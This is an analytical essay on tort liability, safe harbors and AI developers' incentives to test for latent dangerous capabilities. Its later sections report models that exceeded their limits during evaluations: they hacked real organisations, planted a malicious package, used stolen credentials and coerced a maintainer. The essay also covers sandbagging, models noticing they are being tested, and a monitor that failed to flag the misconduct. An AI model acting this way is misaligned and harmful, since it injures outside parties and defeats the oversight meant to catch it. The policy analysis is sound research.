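# Do compliance safe harbors reduce developers' incentive to search for latent dangerous capabilities?

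## The question and the legal terms it depends on

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. These tests miss some abilities. A latent dangerous capability is an ability to cause or help cause serious harm that testing has not yet shown. Finding these capabilities falls mostly to developers, because they hold most of the expertise and technology. Liability law affects how hard they look. One proposed reform is the safe harbor, a rule that protects anyone who meets stated conditions from liability. RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary of an expert panel, lists safe harbors among six tools for governing AI. The worry is that a protected developer may have less reason to search for latent dangerous capabilities.

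### A test before release

Suppose a developer has a new model almost ready for release. Routine tests show that the model can find flaws in software, as leading models now can, but they don't show whether it could help an unskilled criminal build a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and get it into a hospital network. A deeper test might settle this. Security specialists would spend six weeks trying to draw out the model's full capabilities with better tools and some further training, a process called elicitation. The test would cost $3 million and delay the release.

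If the specialists find nothing, the developer has lost the money and the six weeks. If they find the ability, the developer has to build safeguards, restrict access or hold the model back, and it now has a report on file describing what the model can do. The chief executive asks the company's lawyer what the company risks by skipping the test.

A lawyer will think first of tort law, under which injured people sue those who harmed them. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) describe a similar hypothetical in which a company releases a system without carefully evaluating its potential for misuse, and within months someone uses it to make a worm that does millions of dollars of damage. They think the company is plausibly liable under existing law, but add that courts have decided few if any cases about general-purpose models.

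### Search and care

Search is the money, time and skill that a developer puts into finding dangerous capabilities, and the deeper test is an example of it. Care, in the narrow sense used here, is what the developer puts into preventing harm from capabilities it already knows about, such as by blocking requests for malicious code or checking who its customers are. Lawyers often use "care" for both, but search doesn't prevent harm by itself. It changes what the developer knows, and therefore which precautions it sees a reason to take.

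A legal rule that leads a company to take the right level of care can still give it the wrong incentive to search for hidden dangers. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) sets out the standard economic model, in which a company spends *x* on care and an accident causing harm *h* happens with probability *p(x)*, which falls as *x* rises. The best level of care minimizes *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. If courts require exactly that level and make a company pay for the harm whenever it falls short, the company does best by meeting the standard.

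The result is weaker when care has several parts and the court can see only some of them. A court cannot include in its standard what it cannot observe, so the company has no legal reason to get that part right. Shavell gives the example of how often drivers check the rear-view mirror. In a later survey, *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2008) names research and development as another activity that is hard to fit into a negligence standard.

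Searching for latent capabilities resembles research and development in that a court would struggle to judge whether a developer had done enough of it. After a computer worm has spread, a court can establish fairly easily whether the model had a filter against malicious code. It is harder to judge the search, because the court would have to decide whether, say, three weeks of testing was enough, whether the testers were competent, and whether a poor score reflected a limited model or a weak attempt to draw the ability out. A developer could therefore install every safeguard that its known risks call for and be found careful in court, even if it had done very little searching.

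A developer may also search too little even when the court observes everything, because which precautions are reasonable depends on which risks are considered. Under an actual-information rule, courts judge care only by what the defendant actually knew. A developer that never ran the deeper test would then not have to guard against any hacking ability the test would have revealed, and its safeguards could count as adequate because it had kept itself from learning more. Whether tort law allows this depends on the doctrines below.

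### Negligence, strict liability and the duty to test

Negligence is liability only for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. For example, a developer that leaves out a cheap filter all its competitors use may have to pay when a criminal exploits the gap. According to Ramakrishnan's 2026 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law.

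Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for the harm it causes even if it was careful. For example, a firm that stores explosives in a town must pay for the damage from an explosion even if it took every precaution. For the most advanced AI, strict liability is still largely a proposal, and the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has drafted a model bill to introduce it. Courts in some states may also classify AI models as products. Products liability, which mixes strict rules with rules closer to negligence, would then apply.

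Some strict liability rules still depend on what a manufacturer could have known. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), a shipyard electrician with lung disease sued asbestos manufacturers for failing to warn of the danger. The California Supreme Court held that such a plaintiff must show that the risk was "known or knowable" in light of the best scientific knowledge of the time, but need not show that the manufacturer behaved unreasonably. The court gave the example of a manufacturer whose own tests contradicted the rest of the scientific community. That manufacturer might reasonably decide against a warning and so avoid liability for negligence, but it would still be strictly liable. New Jersey's highest court had gone further in a 1982 asbestos case. According to New Jersey Courts material on the decision, manufacturers there were liable even for hazards that the technology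 of the day could not have revealed, a position that many came to see as going too far.

Two other doctrines directly affect the search for risks. A duty to test is a legal duty to look for risks, so failing to look is itself a fault. For example, a company that sells a crop chemical has to find out whether it will kill the neighbors' crops. Constructive knowledge is knowledge that the law attributes to a defendant because a reasonable expert in the same position would have had it. A court can therefore treat the seller as aware of a danger that no one at the company had noticed.

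Both examples come from the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Chapman Chemical Company v. Taylor, et al* (1949). Chapman sold a weedkilling dust, 2,4-D, to rice growers. The dust did not harm rice but badly damaged broad-leaved plants such as cotton, and Chapman warned of this in its own literature. Before the company sold the dust for aerial use, its president hired a pilot for a trial. The president already knew that an airplane could spread the dust and wanted prospective customers to see it. Nobody measured how far the dust would float. Experienced planters had seen other dusts drift 50 to 150 feet. This one could travel for miles, and on a windless morning it reached a cotton field three-quarters of a mile away and ruined much of the crop.

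No evidence showed that Chapman knew about the drift. The court still held the company liable because it had been negligent in not making the tests, and treated it as knowing "what proper tests would have revealed." The rice grower who had ordered the dusting was not held liable, having first asked an experienced local rice specialist, who said the dust would be all right.

A dissenting judge in *Chapman Chemical Co. v. Taylor* would have limited such a duty to the tests that were reasonably necessary in the circumstances. The judge wrote that if one narrow-leaved plant somewhere in the world were vulnerable to the dust, the majority's reasoning would make the company liable for not having tested the dust on that plant, however many others it had tried. This objection has more force for a general-purpose AI model, which people can put to an unlimited number of uses.

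Later courts have mostly treated the duty to test as a matter of degree. *Avoiding product liability claims* describes a "sliding scale," drawn from a federal case about a helicopter crash, that requires more testing for more dangerous products. Courts also consider the manufacturer's expertise. The Fifth Circuit's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973) concerned an insulation worker who had breathed asbestos dust for 33 years without realizing that it could kill. According to an NYU Law course outline, *Products Liability* (2014), the court judged what the manufacturers should have foreseen based on their status as experts and their duty to test. By that standard, an AI developer that employs many of the world's leading specialists would find it hard to argue that it could not have known about a danger.

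### What the plaintiff must prove

Suppose the developer skips the deeper test, the worm shuts down the hospital, and the hospital sues. *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (Judicial Council of California, 2024), the state's standard jury instruction, requires a plaintiff to prove that the defendant was negligent, that the plaintiff was harmed, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The harm here is clear, but to show negligence, the hospital would have to persuade a jury that a reasonable developer would have run the test.

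Causation is hard to prove because the hospital must tie its injury to the missing test, not only to the model's role in building the worm. It must show that the test would have exposed the ability, that the developer would then have withheld the model or added safeguards, and that this would have stopped the attack. The test was never run, so the hospital has no result to show the jury. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favors strict liability for advanced AI, treats this difficulty as one reason to move away from negligence.

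Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when it would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), for example, a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act was wrongful because it raised the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happened, a jury may infer that the act caused it. The reply describes American tort law well, but applying it to AI cases is a prediction, and a developer deciding today whether to pay for a test has to guess how far a future court will relax the requirement.

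Litigants are already disputing in court whether a developer tested its model adequately. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long exchanges with ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o into one week. OpenAI says that it tested the model thoroughly and that the model passed.

### Forms of protection

Now suppose that the developer followed a recognized safety framework that did not call for the deeper test. The law could give that fact more or less weight. From weakest to strongest, the usual forms of protection are these:

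1. *Evidence of due care.* The developer may tell the jury that it followed the framework, and the jury may still decide that a reasonable company would have done more. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe this as the default for regulatory compliance, and they distinguish it from a safe harbor.

2. *Rebuttable presumption.* The court assumes that the developer took reasonable care unless the hospital brings evidence to overturn the assumption. Compliance & Risks, a commercial compliance firm, reports that some American proposals would let good testing practice support a related presumption, that an AI system is not defective.

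3. *Affirmative defense.* The hospital may prove everything required of it and still lose, in whole or in part, if the developer proves the facts that the defense requires. A familiar partial version is the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 405. Comparative Fault of Plaintiff* (2026): a defendant who proves that the plaintiff's own negligence contributed to the harm pays correspondingly less.

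4. *Damages cap.* The developer can lose the case but pays no more than a fixed sum. Under a cap of $50 million, a worm that did $500 million of damage would leave its victims to bear the other $450 million.

5. *Immunity.* The hospital cannot recover at all, however careless the developer was. The usual comparison is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online platforms from liability for content that their users post.

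The ranking is rough. A cap ranks above a complete affirmative defense because it limits what even a developer found negligent must pay, but a high cap might let the hospital recover nearly all its losses, while the defense would leave it with no compensation. Lawmakers can also attach conditions to any of these protections, and the conditions may affect developers' incentive to search more than the strength of the protection does. For example, an immunity open only to developers that ran the deeper test would affect that incentive very differently from one open to all developers.

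### "Did you follow the list?" and "Could anyone have known?"

Two defenses matter most for latent capabilities, and they turn on different questions.

A compliance defense protects a developer that followed a recognized standard, framework or regulation. If those rules do not require the six-week test, the developer can skip it and keep the defense, even if any competent specialist would have predicted what the test would find.

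A development-risk defense protects a developer if scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Compliance with an official checklist does not decide whether the defense succeeds. If existing methods would have exposed a model's hacking ability, for example, the defense fails even if the developer never used them. The defense succeeds if no method available at the time could have exposed that ability, even if the developer neglected an item on the checklist.

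A developer that skips a test can keep a compliance defense but lose a development-risk defense. Much therefore depends on who writes the list of required tests, how often they revise it, and whose knowledge counts as the knowledge of the time.

### Two claims about protection

The argument against safe harbors is that they weaken a developer's financial reason to look for dangerous capabilities. A developer that would have to pay for the damage from the worm has a reason to find out beforehand whether its model can help build one. If a safe harbor removes all or most of that liability, the deeper test still costs $3 million and takes six weeks, but it saves the company much less. Van der Merwe and colleagues make a version of this argument about conditional liability shields, which they expect to weaken companies' incentives to go beyond the official requirements and perhaps to freeze safety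 practice at an early stage.

The rival claim is that protection makes developers more willing to search because it removes the penalty for finding bad news. Without it, the specialists' report could become the hospital's best evidence, because it would show that the developer knew of the danger. A company that foresees this may prefer to have no report. The same three writers also acknowledge that fear of liability could discourage companies from investigating or documenting risks. Ramakrishnan goes further and argues that any form of compensatory liability tends to have this effect.

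Both arguments are about self-interested companies, and both could be right about different laws. They differ on whether a developer without a safe harbor is more afraid of paying for a danger it missed or of having to answer for one it found. If it mainly fears paying for a missed danger, a safe harbor that does not require the deeper test will lead the chief executive to cancel that test. If it mainly fears having to answer for what it finds, the chief executive would have canceled the test even without a safe harbor, and a safe harbor that still holds after a bad result might get the test approved.

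## How latent capabilities are found, missed and found late

The six-week test the chief executive is considering is a dangerous-capability evaluation, an attempt to find out whether a model can do a particular kind of harm. These evaluations have five steps, and a developer can miss a capability at any of them.

### From a threat to a verdict

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to find the worst that a capable attacker could do with gpt-oss, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. Anyone can download gpt-oss, retrain it and run it on their own computers, and OpenAI cannot recall it.

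1. *Threat model.* The testers decide who might cause harm, and how. OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a seven-figure computing budget, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

2. *Task set.* Nobody can safely test the harm itself, so the testers pick tasks that stand in for its difficult steps. In biology, OpenAI used questions about laboratory work, such as finding the mistake in a written procedure. For hacking it used small simulated networks and capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

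3. *Elicitation.* To draw out the model's full ability, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to stop refusing dangerous requests, trained it to search the web while answering biology questions, and gave it 264 hacking challenges to practice on.

4. *Score.* The testers count how many tasks the model gets right, often next to a score for human experts. On the questions about faulty procedures, the expert mark was 54 percent.

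5. *Comparison with a threshold.* OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its own safety policy, defines a "High" level of capability. A model reaches it in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere.

The last step takes more judgment than the others, because no particular score on laboratory questions marks the point at which a novice could make a weapon. OpenAI instead compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, an earlier model it had already judged to be below High. Gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology benchmarks, did worse on the other three, and did no better on any hacking test. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High either. But if OpenAI had underestimated o3, this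 comparison would have led it to underestimate gpt-oss too.

### Why a low score is only a lower bound

Solving a task in a fair test shows that a model can do it, but failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers didn't bring it out. On one of OpenAI's biology benchmarks, which asks about the stages of creating a biological threat, the release version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score didn't measure its knowledge. After retraining, it scored above the human expert level of about 20 percent.

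Some of that gain came from removing the refusals and some from new skill, so a fair objection to this kind of elicitation is that further training may add an ability instead of revealing one. The objection matters little for an open-weight model, since an attacker can do the same training, but it matters more for a model that customers can reach only through the developer's servers.

In 2024, researchers built password-locked models, which they trained to answer well when the prompt contained a certain string of text and badly when it did not. The researchers therefore knew that the ability was there. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes how a little further training on correct answers recovers it. But this method requires correct answers, which a tester may not have when looking for an ability that no human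 has or that nobody has thought of.

A much more ordinary reason for a low score is that the testers stopped too soon. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much scores depend on the computation that testers allow. The team works mainly at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which develops Claude, on five sets of problems in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, and added AISI's hacking tests of ten models. Each model could use far more tokens (the words and word fragments it reads and writes) than published tests usually allow. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, the team allowed 5 million tokens instead of the usual 64,000 or so. The models could also keep submitting answers, and in some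 runs they learned each time whether the answer was right.

Larger budgets raised scores substantially in hacking, mathematics and the expert questions, and less on other benchmarks. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and were more reliable, so a fixed budget can understate each generation's abilities by more than it did the previous one's. A developer that repeats last year's test on this year's model may therefore be running a weaker test. Telling a model whether its answer is right is a generous form of help and would be unrealistic in medicine, but a hacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked.

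Testers who make only a few attempts can miss a capability that an attacker could find by making many. Suppose a model completes some attack 2 percent of the time and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is then 1 − 0.98^*k*. Testers who try five times have about a 90 percent chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who tries 100 times has about an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once. In a related calculation, Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional-level hacking challenges. They thought that many attempts feasible for an attacker privately searching public code for flaws, but a deterrent for one who has to stay unnoticed on a live network.

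Small obstacles can also hide an ability. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) note that a CAPTCHA or a badly built menu may make an agent fail a task it could otherwise complete. Models may also recognize that they are being tested, or underperform on the test. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic testing, cites a finding by METR, an independent testing organization, that on certain tasks, differences in elicitation, such as tools and prompting, affected results much more than differences between model versions.

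A low score does not always hide a latent capability. OpenAI tried several further ways of improving gpt-oss at hacking, and none added more than four percentage points. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of security agents, found that success rose with the money spent per task on hacking challenges, but not necessarily on a set of defensive investigations. Scores can also be too high when test questions leak into training data, as Kapoor and colleagues note. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists.

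*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that developers should publish each result as a lower bound and disclose how they obtained it, so that others know what went untested. Reporting only that a model "did not reach the threshold" omits how hard testers tried to get it there.

### Three ways to miss a capability

When a dangerous capability comes to light after release, the earlier testing failed to show it for one of three reasons.

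- *A known test was not run.* A suitable test existed and the developer left it out, as the developer in the worm example would do by skipping the six-week test. The decision may be reasonable when the developer makes it. OpenAI's framework also covers AI self-improvement, for example, but Wallace and colleagues did no worst-case training in that area because they thought gpt-oss was nowhere near the threshold.

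- *A known test was run weakly.* The developer chose suitable tasks but allowed too few attempts or too little computation, or used poor tools or inexperienced testers. Wallace and colleagues concede that they may have fallen short in this way. Their tools were basic, and their hacking exercises included no real "zero-days," which are flaws that a program's maker does not yet know about.

- *No adequate test existed.* No available method would have shown the capability. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, warned early on that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected. They wanted developers to repeat their risk assessments after release whenever significant new information about a model's capabilities appeared.

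People will disagree about where a given case belongs. A test that looks weak in hindsight may have been the best available at the time, and the results on token budgets suggest that the standard for a strong test rises with every generation of models. It is also unclear whether "no adequate test existed" should cover cases where nobody had built a test but a competent team could have done so in a month. How courts would treat a capability missed in this way is a separate question.

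### What the search costs

Running an existing test is usually the cheapest kind of search. *Beyond Success Rate*, for example, uses small budgets and examines what an agent gains from more than 80 cents per task.

The cost of strengthening a test varies widely. Kapoor and colleagues favor open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts one long, realistic task and experts read the record of what it did. Their own trial, in which an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store, cost about $1,000. Nearly all of that went on checking whether Apple had approved the app, while building it took $25 of computation. An Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents wrote a compiler cost about $20,000. Across the field, costs ran from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, with no clear relation to difficulty. The time experts spend judging the results can add substantially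 to the cost.

Worst-case training costs much more, because a developer that wants to match the attacker OpenAI imagined needs a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The developer also needs good test questions. For one of its biology benchmarks, OpenAI had scientists with doctorates write out laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that nobody could find online, then introduce errors. The resulting benchmark has 52 procedures with three questions each, and 12 other scientists took part of the test to provide the human score.

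Where no adequate test exists, the developer has to pay for research, and nobody knows in advance how much it will cost. AISI's experience gives some idea of how long such research takes. After an incident in July 2026, its researchers built a new evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios, ran it on eight models and published the results by late October. This took less than three months, but they already knew from the incident what to look for.

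How a developer responds to a change in its liability depends partly on the type of search. It can budget a fixed amount for running an existing test. Strengthening a test has no natural stopping point, so the developer has to decide when more work is no longer worthwhile. Open-ended research may take time and money and find nothing, and it is probably the easiest to cut.

### What reviews found after the event

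Testers have distinguished a model's abilities from its tendencies since at least 2023. A model may be able to break into a hospital's network but never do so unless someone asks. When a criminal uses a model as a tool, its abilities and safeguards matter most. To cause harm unprompted, a model needs both the ability and some tendency to use it. The best-documented testing failures in 2026 mainly concerned tendencies rather than latent capabilities, but they show how testing misses problems and how later review finds them.

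On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

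The review had missed some transcripts. In August, while collecting files for an outside investigation by METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude read the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but by September it thought the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real.

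Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed a problem this severe. Repeating them more often would probably not have helped, because none of the existing tests combined mixed signals about whether the exercise was real with a task that had no permitted solution. The four incidents involved only seven runs, but when Anthropic rebuilt the main features of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, the model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time.

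Anthropic appears to have had no adequate test in this case. A critic could reply that such a test was not very hard to build, since the company had added a similar one by September. Anthropic had also published reports of milder forms of the same behavior in earlier models, so it had some reason to look further.

AISI had a similar experience during a hacking exercise on seven models. To measure the most the models could do, the exercise ran with internet access deliberately on and the developers' safety filters off. On July 28, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of the 122 runs, a model had acted against real people or organizations outside the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to Mythos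 5, which AISI had used in 43 runs. In the worst of the nine, the model submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. General network monitoring caught the problem, and nobody was watching the evaluation itself as it ran.

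*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up investigation, shows what a review can add once it has a specific event to examine. The researchers went back to the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They edited the summary it was working from, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let it continue in a simulation. It went on with the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. Yet when asked directly, the model often said that attacking would harm a real person. A developer who tested it only by asking questions would therefore have been reassured and had no reason to look again.

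Later review can also miss problems. Anthropic checked whether one of its offline monitors, an automated system that reads transcripts afterwards, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning described the environment as simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about 50 percent.

### Reasons to search apart from liability

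Developers paid for much of this work without a court order. Some of their reasons for searching, and any statutory testing duties, would remain even if a safe harbor removed all their liability.

The evidence is clearest for companies' own safety policies. OpenAI's framework set the threshold for the gpt-oss tests, and an internal OpenAI group reviewed them. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release the models. But a company that writes its own policy also chooses which areas to test and how hard to test them, and it can change the policy. Such a policy seems most likely to ensure that the developer runs the tests named in the policy.

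Government testing gives developers another reason to search for latent capabilities before the testers do, because the testers may find something the developer missed. Anthropic gave AISI a version of Claude Mythos Preview to evaluate, and Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested a version of Claude Opus 4.5 before its release. Developers' control over access limits this pressure. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that when outside assessors do see non-public information, they usually do so under individually negotiated contracts, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

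Customers can push developers toward more safety work or less. Brundage and colleagues argue that users, investors and insurers need reliable ways to check developers' safety claims, and they recommend that governments make audits part of their purchasing. The need for this recommendation suggests that buyers do not yet demand much checking. Anthropic's account of training Mythos 5 shows the opposite pressure. The company made one version with some early training exercises meant to teach the model to respect limits, and one without them. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but the gap was within the usual variation. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it, expecting customers to agree. It now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. The decision concerned training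 rather than the search for latent capabilities, but developers would face the same pressure over a test that delays a popular product.

Staff could plausibly add pressure too, though these episodes offer little evidence of it. Anthropic's agreement with METR lets employees share confidential information with the investigators, so anyone who thinks the company tested too little can tell an outsider. Yet in the choice between the two versions of Mythos 5, employees' preferences counted in favor of the one that scored worse.

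Reputation is the hardest motive to assess. Anthropic searched its own records, published what it found and released the full transcript of the worst incident, so it evidently saw some value in being open. Press coverage was not especially favorable. TechSpot called the disclosure a "mea culpa" in "classic corpo-speak." Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asked whether the announcement was marketing, and one of its analysts summed up the company's message as "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." A developer that expects this reception still has a reason to look for failures that outsiders would discover anyway, but less reason to look for those that would otherwise stay hidden.

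## What a test is worth to a developer under each liability rule

Liability gives a developer a further reason to search only if the result could save it money. Economists call that saving the private value of information. It is what the developer expects to pay if it decides without the test result, minus what it expects to pay if it decides with it. The social value of information is the same difference calculated for everyone, including the people who might be hurt. A liability rule gives developers the right incentive to search if they gain from a test exactly when society does.

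A test result has value to a developer only if it can change a decision. If the developer will install every safeguard whatever the test finds, the result is worth nothing to it. Timing matters for the same reason. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, stress that a company must learn of a danger before it chooses its precautions, because it cannot prevent an accident that has already happened.

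### A worked example

A simplified version of the chief executive's choice shows how much the rules differ. The figures are new and chosen for easy arithmetic. There is a 5 percent chance that a model has a latent capability. If it has the capability and the developer does nothing, there is a 10 percent chance that someone will use it to cause $4 billion of harm. A $2 million test shows for certain whether the model has the capability, and a $30 million safeguard eliminates the risk.

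Assume too that the developer is risk-neutral, so it cares only about average costs. A risk-neutral person, as Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, explains, treats a 10 percent chance of paying $100,000 as equivalent to paying $10,000 for certain. The developer then has three options:

- *Release the model with no test and no safeguard.* The expected harm is 5 percent of 10 percent of $4 billion, or $20 million.
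- *Install the safeguard without testing.* This costs $30 million.
- *Test, and install the safeguard only if the test finds the capability.* This costs $2 million for the test plus 5 percent of $30 million, or $3.5 million in all.

Testing is by far the cheapest option for society. It saves $16.5 million compared with releasing the model untested, or $18.5 million before subtracting the cost of the test. Installing the safeguard without testing first would cost $30 million and prevent only $20 million of expected harm, so a developer that hasn't tested has a good argument for releasing the model without it. That argument matters a great deal under some of the rules below.

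Suppose the capability is present with probability *q* and, if present, would cause expected harm *H*. The safeguard costs *s*, which is less than *H*, and the test costs *t*. The test is worth running when *t + qs* is less than both *qH* and *s*.

### Rules that make an untested developer pay

Under strict liability the developer pays for whatever harm its model causes, so its costs are the same as society's. It pays $3.5 million on average if it tests and $20 million if it doesn't, so it tests. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, proved the general result for an injurer who doesn't know whether an activity is dangerous but can find out at a fixed cost, for instance through more laboratory tests. According to the summary in *Learning by Negligence* (Goeschl and Pfrommer, 2015), strict liability leads this injurer to acquire the right amount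 of information and take the right amount of care. The court only has to establish who caused the harm and how large it was, so it doesn't have to judge the testing.

Negligence can do as well if it includes a duty to test. Shavell's version, "complete" negligence, makes injurers liable if they fall short of either the best level of care or the best level of knowledge. A developer that skips the $2 million test is at fault for that alone and expects to pay $20 million in damages. If it tests and acts on the result, it spends $3.5 million and owes nothing more. Bajtelsmit and Thistle analyze a stricter form, in which anyone who stays uninformed is negligent. They assume that information is free, in which case the two forms lead to the same result for a risk-neutral injurer. When tests cost money, the difference matters because Shavell's form excuses a developer for skipping a test that costs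 more than it is worth. The dissenting judge in the Arkansas weedkiller case wanted a limit of roughly this kind.

A court can also disregard whether the developer tested and judge only its safeguards, as if it had known what a test would have shown. In the example, the developer was negligent if the model had the capability and the developer hadn't added the safeguard. A developer that doesn't test again expects to pay $20 million, so it tests. This is close to the majority's approach in the weedkiller case.

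If a court applying such a standard assumes knowledge only where a test was worth its cost, developers have the right incentive to search, according to Shavell. If it always assumes knowledge, however expensive the test, their incentive is too strong. Both versions lead to the same choice for a $2 million test worth $18.5 million.

These results depend heavily on whether developers can pay and what courts can observe. Strict liability fails if the developer cannot afford the damages. The duty to test also works only if a court can tell whether the developer tested properly.

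### When ignorance lowers the standard

The actual-information rule reverses the developer's choice. A developer that hasn't tested knows only that there is a 5 percent chance of a capability that would cause $400 million of expected harm. That averages $20 million of harm, which a reasonable developer wouldn't spend $30 million to prevent. Due care therefore requires no precaution, and the developer owes nothing if the disaster happens.

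If the developer tests and finds the capability, due care requires the safeguard. Testing therefore costs the developer an average of $3.5 million, compared with nothing if it doesn't test and leaves the victims to bear the $20 million of expected harm.

The same comparison can be made for many levels of harm. Let *x\*(h)* be the best amount to spend on care against a harm of size *h*. A risk-neutral developer that always meets the standard gains this much from a free test:

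*x\*(average harm) − average of x\*(harm)*

The first term is what the developer has to spend without knowing the test result, and the second is what it has to spend, on average, once it knows the result. If the second is larger, the developer is better off not knowing.

A table of care levels in Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* can show how this difference changes sign. With no care, the chance of an accident is 15 percent. Spending 3 on care cuts it to 10 percent, and spending 6 cuts it to 8 percent. If an accident causes a harm of 100, spending 3 minimizes total cost. By the same calculation, the best amount to spend is nothing for a harm of 50, and 6 for a harm of 200 or 300.

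If a product's accidents will do harm of either 0 or 100, with equal probability, an untested firm expects harm of 50 and doesn't have to spend anything. A firm that tests has to spend 0 or 3, depending on the result, for an average of 1.5, so the test makes it worse off. If the harm will instead be 100 or 300, again with equal probability, an untested firm expects harm of 200 and has to spend 6. A firm that tests has to spend 3 or 6, for an average of 4.5, so the test saves it money.

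The results differ because of the shape of *x\**, the best level of care. Between 0 and 100, *x\** stays at zero for a while and then rises. This makes it convex over the values in that comparison, so care at the average harm is less than the average of the two levels of care. Between 100 and 300, *x\** rises and then levels off, and the inequality is reversed. Bajtelsmit and Thistle state that information has negative private value if and only if an informed injurer's average spending on care, plus a premium for bearing risk, exceeds what an uninformed injurer spends. They describe this result as essentially the one Shavell reached in 1992. The premium is zero for a risk-neutral firm, so convexity is enough to give information negative private value.

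In the AI example, the switch comes when the chance of the capability reaches 7.5 percent. Above that, expected harm exceeds the safeguard's $30 million cost, so even a developer that hasn't tested has to install it. At 8 percent, the developer would spend $30 million without the test or an average of $4.4 million with it. It will be eager to test, because a clean result excuses it from buying the safeguard.

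The actual-information rule therefore discourages searching for dangers that look unlikely and encourages searching for those that look likely. Many latent capabilities probably look unlikely, since a developer with strong grounds to suspect one would often have to guard against it anyway. The rule can also discourage preliminary work, because a cheap check that raised the developer's estimate from 7 to 8 percent would raise its expected costs from nothing to $4.4 million.

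Bajtelsmit and Thistle also say that the private value of information exceeds its social value under negligence rules in general. The example contradicts this. Before subtracting the price of the test, information is worth $18.5 million to society and minus $1.5 million to a developer under the actual-information rule. Their formula subtracts the losses that victims bear after an injurer becomes informed, which assumes that an uninformed injurer would have compensated them. But under the actual-information rule, an uninformed injurer who meets the standard pays nothing either. This error does not affect their condition for when an injurer is better off uninformed.

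### Safe harbors in the same example

Now suppose developers that follow a recognized framework are immune and all others are strictly liable. If the framework does not mention the test, a developer that follows it can skip the test and owe nothing. Testing would cost $3.5 million if the developer acted on a bad result. If the immunity would hold even after a bad result, the developer could ignore the result and lose only the $2 million spent on the test, but skipping the test would still be cheaper.

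If the framework requires the test, and requires the safeguard whenever the test finds the capability, a developer that skips the test loses the immunity. Developers therefore face the same choice as under strict liability.

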